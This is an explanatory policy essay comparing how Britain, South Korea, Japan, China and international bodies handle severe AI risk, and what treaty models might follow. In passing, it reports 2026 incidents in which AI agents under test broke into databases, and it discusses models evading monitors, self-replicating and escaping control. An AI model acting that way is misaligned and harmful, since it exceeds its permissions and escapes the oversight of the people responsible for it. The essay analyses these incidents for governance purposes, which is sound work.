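The G7 governments arranged a check on the code through a reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. The framework is essentially a long questionnaire. A company describes how it identifies and classifies risks, what tests it runs, how it protects its models and handles incidents, and how it labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT.

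The answers are voluntary, and the OECD does not audit them or test any models. Anyone can compare two companies' answers and see, for example, that one tests for biological risks and the other does not. This comparison is useful because the code lets each company decide how much attention a risk deserves. But a company with poor safeguards still takes part correctly if it describes them accurately.

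Under the framework, companies report how they manage risk, but neither the G7 nor the OECD has set a threshold for when that risk is too high.

### China's warnings and its binding rules

China had a binding rule on generative AI before the Bletchley summit. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. China therefore already requires the kind of pre-release check that the British business secretary thinks Britain could not adopt alone.

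The check mostly covers other dangers, however. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A national standard of April 2025 turns these aims into 31 risk categories with numerical test requirements. A 2024 technical document that preceded the standard required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Chinese regulators are thus willing to set exact thresholds for AI models, at least for content. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but companies that must pass the assessment have an obvious reason to follow it.

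China addresses weapons and loss of control in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national standards committee TC260 and the country's cyber emergency centre updated it in September 2025, and the new version is usually called Framework 2.0. It covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the misuse of open-source models and the loss of human control over AI, and it made "prevent loss of control" a principle of governance. Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance.

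One of its warnings uses "loss of control" in another sense. It concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in a translation that Zhang and colleagues quote. Here people lose control of the knowledge, because a model has learned it in training and may pass it on to anyone who asks. The Seoul ministers would have called this helping non-state actors. The mention of missiles is also similar to their concern with "means of delivery".

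The drafters proposed grading risks by a system's use, scale and intelligence, but did not say which grade should stop a release. In its emergency planning, the Chinese government put AI security incidents on a national list of dangers to monitor in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later guidance sorts incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity. This mostly helps officials respond after an incident.

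The clearest Chinese thresholds for severe risk come from outside government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework for developers, with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One biological red line, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", closely resembles the phrase about weapons in the White House commitments of 2023.

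Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update added a promise to better assess misuse in "frontier fields", which may mean weapons. Few of the results are public. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluations, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the findings.

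Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. That would be easier in China than in Britain because China already has a registration system. Its authorities could add a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons to an assessment that companies must pass. Chinese regulators can also act without naming a category in law. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, the authorities quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because they were worried about data security.

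### Does signing predict legislating?

The table compares the four countries. It leaves out later texts, since most of the rules are older than the ones from autumn 2026.

| Country | Severe-risk texts joined in 2023 and 2024 | Binding rule | Does it name weapons or loss of control? | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Hiroshima code, Bletchley, Seoul | No law on frontier AI | No law to name them | Companies |
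| South Korea | Bletchley, Seoul | AI Basic Act, with fines on hold | Only in guidance, and only loss of control | Government for compute, companies for acceptable risk |
| Japan | Hiroshima code, Bletchley, Seoul | AI law of 2025, without penalties | No | Companies |
| China | Bletchley | Interim Measures, for public services | Only in non-binding documents | Government for content, nobody with binding force for severe risk |

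Signing international statements does not seem to predict passing laws in these cases. Britain and South Korea co-chaired a summit and signed the same statement about severe risk, but only South Korea passed a law. Japan joined more of the texts than South Korea did but chose guidance. China joined the fewest, yet it alone requires an assessment before release, and that rule is older than any of the texts.

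A government's existing habits and interests seem to be a better guide to what it does with the categories. China already supervised online content closely, so it extended that system to AI. Britain relies on foreign developers for access to the best models and is afraid of annoying them. South Korea relies on them too, but its law covers very few models and carries trivial fines, so it had less reason to worry about annoying them.

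Four countries are too few to show whether signing changes what a government does, and all four signed at least one text, so there is no non-signatory to compare them with. Signing might still affect how officials describe the danger. British ministers used the Seoul phrase about evading human oversight when they proposed changes to the cyber bill, and South Korean officials included loss of control in their guidance. But Chinese officials also adopted the term "loss of control", and China did not sign in Seoul, so they probably took it from the Bletchley text or from research that all four governments read.

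## From declarations to a treaty

The EU, California and South Korea can regulate only companies that do business in their jurisdictions, and the international declarations are not binding. A treaty could bind governments, including those that host the most advanced AI developers. Governments have turned voluntary guidelines on other hazards into treaties. They did this for hazardous chemicals after nine years of following the guidelines voluntarily, and for nuclear accidents within five months of a disaster.

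### How guidelines on chemicals became a convention

In the early 1980s, companies exported pesticides that their own governments had banned at home, often to countries with too few inspectors to know what was arriving. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985. Two years later, the UN Environment Programme issued guidelines on sharing information about traded chemicals.

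In 1989 the two organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent. A government that had banned a chemical reported the ban to them, and they sent a summary of the dangers to the other participating countries. Each country then said whether it would accept further imports, and exporting countries were supposed to respect the answer. The procedure was voluntary, but well over a hundred countries took part and named an office to handle the correspondence.

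Many developing countries wanted binding rules. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments agreed to aim for a fully working procedure by 2000, possibly through a binding agreement. Negotiators met from March 1996 to March 1998, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention that September. It took effect in 2004, after fifty ratifications.

The convention obliged governments to follow a procedure that their officials already knew, for an initial list of 27 chemicals. It didn't ban any chemical. It probably succeeded mainly because every government could therefore estimate what compliance would cost. The list is in an annex, so the parties can add a chemical without renegotiating the whole treaty.

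Governments have no comparable practice with AI. The closest is the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, but companies fill it in, and no government has to decide anything based on the answers. Chemicals are also much easier to identify, because a laboratory can test the contents of a drum at a port. Nobody inspects a model that a user downloads, and testers still disagree about how to measure a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

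Parties to the Rotterdam Convention add chemicals by consensus, and since 2006 a few governments have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, although the convention's expert committee found that it met the criteria. An AI treaty could easily have the same weakness.

### Two conventions after Chernobyl

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published guidelines in 1984 on helping other countries in a nuclear emergency, and in 1985 on warning them about a release of radiation. States were slow to use either set. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radioactive dust on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

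Government experts met in Vienna in July and turned the guidelines into two draft treaties in four weeks. The IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The convention on emergency assistance took effect in February 1987.

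Under the notification convention, a government must tell affected countries "forthwith" about an accident whose fallout could be of "radiological safety significance" to them. The drafters set no numerical threshold for that significance. They also exempted nuclear weapons accidents, though the nuclear powers said they would report these voluntarily.

The disaster created the political will, but the negotiators worked so quickly because they started from an existing text and only had to agree on a modest duty. The Soviet Union also had a reason to look cooperative after its silence.

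The closest AI equivalent is the series of break-ins by models under test in 2026. They alarmed governments, but no public record shows that anyone died. Other countries have no equivalent of the Swedish alarm. If a model evades its monitors inside a company's laboratory, a foreign government will probably learn about it only if the company or its home government discloses it. Both superpowers supported the new conventions in 1986, whereas the United States now opposes new international controls on AI.

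The IAEA's members agreed on a binding trigger without first setting a numerical threshold. AI negotiators could do the same for a duty to share information, because a false alarm would do little harm. A vague trigger would be harder to accept if it obliged a company to stop training a model.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The signatories include the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. None had ratified it by mid-2025.

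The treaty's parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply its rules to public authorities, but for private companies they can choose other measures to the same end. They must also have a system for identifying and reducing risks, based on how severe and likely each one is, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

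The convention does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A deadly attack would violate the right to life, so the general duty to reduce risks could cover the example model's help to a novice. But the convention does not define how much help is too much or require anyone to withhold the model. A government could comply by asking the developer for a risk assessment.

The convention's exceptions also exclude much of what the severe-risk texts cover. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not apply to national defence at all. It excludes research and development too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition might cover a test in which a model breaks into a hospital's records, though the drafters were probably not thinking of such a case.

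### What the UN meetings produced

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and describes the event as the first forum of its kind with a mandate from the General Assembly. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* instead reports over 3,000 participants and 163 countries.

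Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, had said that the meeting "should spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). Governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. The Geneva meeting resulted in an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs published on 8 September (Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026)). The summary is the co-chairs' account of the discussion, so it doesn't commit any state to anything.

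The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named "red lines" as one of four priorities at the meeting, along with safety, capacity and transparency, IISD reported. The common theme of the governments' statements, however, was access to the technology. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements offered very little on how to keep AI from endangering peace or security, and that governments disagreed about human rights. A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, where the new co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings.

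Severe risk got much more attention at the Security Council on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

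The Council deals with international peace and security, so France, which convened the meeting, had to show that AI fell within the Council's remit. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. France thus used the familiar risk categories as a legal reason for the Council to take up the subject.

The invited speakers also used these categories. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Dario Amodei of Anthropic named misuse and loss of control, the two risks governments had chosen at Bletchley. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe, which is close to what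 OpenAI had promised in Seoul.

The meeting was a briefing and produced no resolution. Its most useful result may be that Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue agreed on one practical measure, better international reporting of AI incidents. Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been a victim of one of the break-ins, went furthest, suggesting that companies should have to share full "traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

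### Red lines and a body to convene states

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and have robust enforcement. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any.

The organisers say a red line can apply to what people do with AI or to what an AI system itself can do. Their examples of uses include putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Their examples of system behaviours include self-replication without explicit human authorisation, which is very close to the Seoul ministers' wording. But a ban on this ability would be much stricter than the Seoul text, because the ministers only recognised that it could be dangerous.

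The organisers presented these as examples and left the final list to governments. This made the Call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part, which is writing a test for each ban. A ban on "helping to build a weapon" can't be enforced without one, for the same reasons that "meaningfully assist" needs one. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for red lines in September 2026, but he sought agreement only from the governments that host AI companies and those involved in their supply chains, together with independent verification (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)).

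The September Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to explore creating a body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It focuses on this institution more than on a list of prohibitions.

The last of these functions is the most unusual. For example, when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold, such an institution could have called governments together before the release. Those governments could have compared evidence and asked the United States to intervene, but they could not have stopped OpenAI themselves, because the leaders did not mention a power to prohibit releases. The institution would also need its own thresholds, or each company would decide when governments should meet.

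Some non-governmental proposals include a power to stop development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier ideas, recommends a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have states halt potentially unsafe training once the institutes decide that AI is too close to loss of control.

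The institutes know more about testing than diplomats do, but they would also have to decide how much risk is tolerable, which is a value judgement. And the treaty would have to give Britain's institute, for example, much stronger powers than it has at home.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and includes provisions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law. Such drafts partly answer LawAI's earlier complaint that people calling for a binding treaty had not explained what it would control.

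### What existing law might already require

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A new treaty is one of at least three legal routes.

States already have a general duty not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states, as the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. If a government knew that a company's agents were repeatedly breaking into another country's official databases and did nothing, that country could argue that the government had breached this duty.

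The non-binding declarations could matter in such a case, because a government that has publicly recognised that models may evade human oversight cannot easily claim that it did not know of the danger. The injured state would still have to show what the government knew and what it could reasonably have done. The Court can also hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

The Security Council could also impose duties without a treaty. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. A similar resolution could oblige states to make developers test whether their AI models could help with such weapons. It would bind all UN members, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. Two of them made their reluctance clear in September.

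### The positions of the United States, Russia and China

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead. The American argument is mainly that international rules could slow useful research and give other governments influence over an industry the United States leads.

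The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, answered that the companies themselves were saying "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". In a panel discussion covered by Communications of the ACM, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute addressed the more general fear that red lines would stop innovation. He said unregulated development is not the same as progress, and pointed to cooperation on nuclear technology. Neither reply shows that a treaty would place only a small burden on developers. A ban on help with biological weapons would restrict them very little, while a limit on training could restrict them a great deal, so the American objection is much stronger against some proposals than others.

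Russia's representative objected that states should set controls at the national level and that international dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. These conditions would keep companies and outside experts out of the decisions and give Russia a veto over any joint text.

China is less opposed to a treaty than the United States is. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarizes China's position as a call for shared global governance. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, China is also building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. But China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "clique" that forces other countries to take sides, and said every country should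 be free to choose its technology. He also promoted open-source models.

The Call for Control partly answers the objection about cliques, since it remains open to all countries and proposes that UN members design the institution. China's support for open models is harder to reconcile with a strict treaty. States could agree to withdraw models above a certain threshold, but nobody could withdraw a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Negotiators would have to require testing before a developer publishes the weights, and China already requires an assessment of public AI services before release.

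### Can anyone verify an AI treaty?

Each government would want to know that the others were keeping their promises. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and outsiders cannot yet check how much computation went into training it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent because it has no inspection system. This is partly because laboratories use the same equipment for medicine and weapons, and the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001.

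Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, reply that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Auditing this process is easier than proving that a model is harmless, because the auditor checks whether the company tested the model, secured its weights and followed up on bad results. Training at the frontier also takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide.

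Such audits would work best at companies that cooperate. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. An AI inspectorate could similarly miss a model that a state trained in an undeclared facility, or dangerous abilities that developers had learned to get from smaller training runs. These gaps are a good reason not to rely on a treaty alone, but a weaker reason to have none, because much of the present risk comes from a small number of companies whose data centres are well known.

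### Would a treaty fix the categories too early?

A treaty using the wording that ministers chose in Seoul would not have covered the break-ins by AI models two years later, at least not as cyberattacks. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) considers the more basic question of whether states should use international law to govern AI at all.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines one possible answer, a framework convention. States first agree on general duties and a way to make decisions, then add the details in separate agreements called protocols. They did this for the ozone layer. The 1985 convention contained few firm duties, and a protocol two years later limited specific chemicals. For AI, the convention could name misuse and loss of control as risks, while protocols set tests that experts could revise.

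The Rotterdam Convention's annex is a simpler version of the same idea. Both approaches would let governments add a risk they had overlooked. But both also postpone disputes, and a government that dislikes a protocol can try to block it later, as the asbestos exporters have done with additions to the annex.

### States that fear exclusion

Many governments have no frontier developer and worry more about missing out on AI than about a rogue model. A treaty could make this worse if it let countries with powerful models keep them and stopped others from catching up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly distinguished five recognised nuclear powers from all other parties, many of which still resent the distinction. Delangue told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and the rest.

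The non-proliferation treaty also offered the other states access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The leaders behind the Call for Control seem to have had a similar bargain in mind. They want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" and to give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for an intergovernmental AI organisation that would help with technology transfer as well as compliance.

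These offers are still vague about who would pay. The Rotterdam Convention is more encouraging because it gave poorer countries concrete rights to receive information and to have exporters respect their refusal to import. An AI treaty could similarly entitle them to see safety test results for models that their hospitals and power companies use.

### What consensus did to the weapons talks

States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person controlling each strike. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting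 negotiations.

A clear majority supported a binding protocol early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed:

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
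| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" at any point. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and might be expected to blame its opponents. But the news report also describes a softened agreement without binding rules, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement", since the talks will at least continue until 2028.

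The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect. Armies want autonomous weapons, but hardly any government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen, so consensus on severe risk may be somewhat easier to reach. Still, Russia had asked for this kind of procedure at the Security Council two months earlier, and the procedure let a small minority remove every firm duty from a text that most states supported.

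Supporters of a treaty could leave such a forum and write one among themselves, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A ban on nuclear weapons was adopted by vote in 2017, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have a similar problem. It could still have some influence on developers outside the member countries, because they sell to customers and depend on suppliers inside them. The Netherlands, for example, signed both declarations in autumn 2026 and is home to the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

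### A narrower agreement

Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention unless it also specified what governments must require of developers. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* compares many proposed AI treaties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept nuclear tests and waste out of Antarctica but did nothing about the arms race elsewhere.

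An agreement to report serious AI incidents seems more promising. It resembles the first convention after Chernobyl and would require little of the "global governance" that Kratsios opposes. The Center on International Cooperation also notes that the United States and China already have a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents. Governments would first need the common definition that Bengio asked for, since even the EU and California disagree about which incidents a developer must report.

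A treaty could follow the Chernobyl convention and require governments to report only incidents that might matter to another country. The developer's government would not have to tell anyone if the example model evaded its monitors inside a sealed test, but it would have to warn other countries at once if the model got onto the internet unmonitored, even before it knew whether the model had done any damage.
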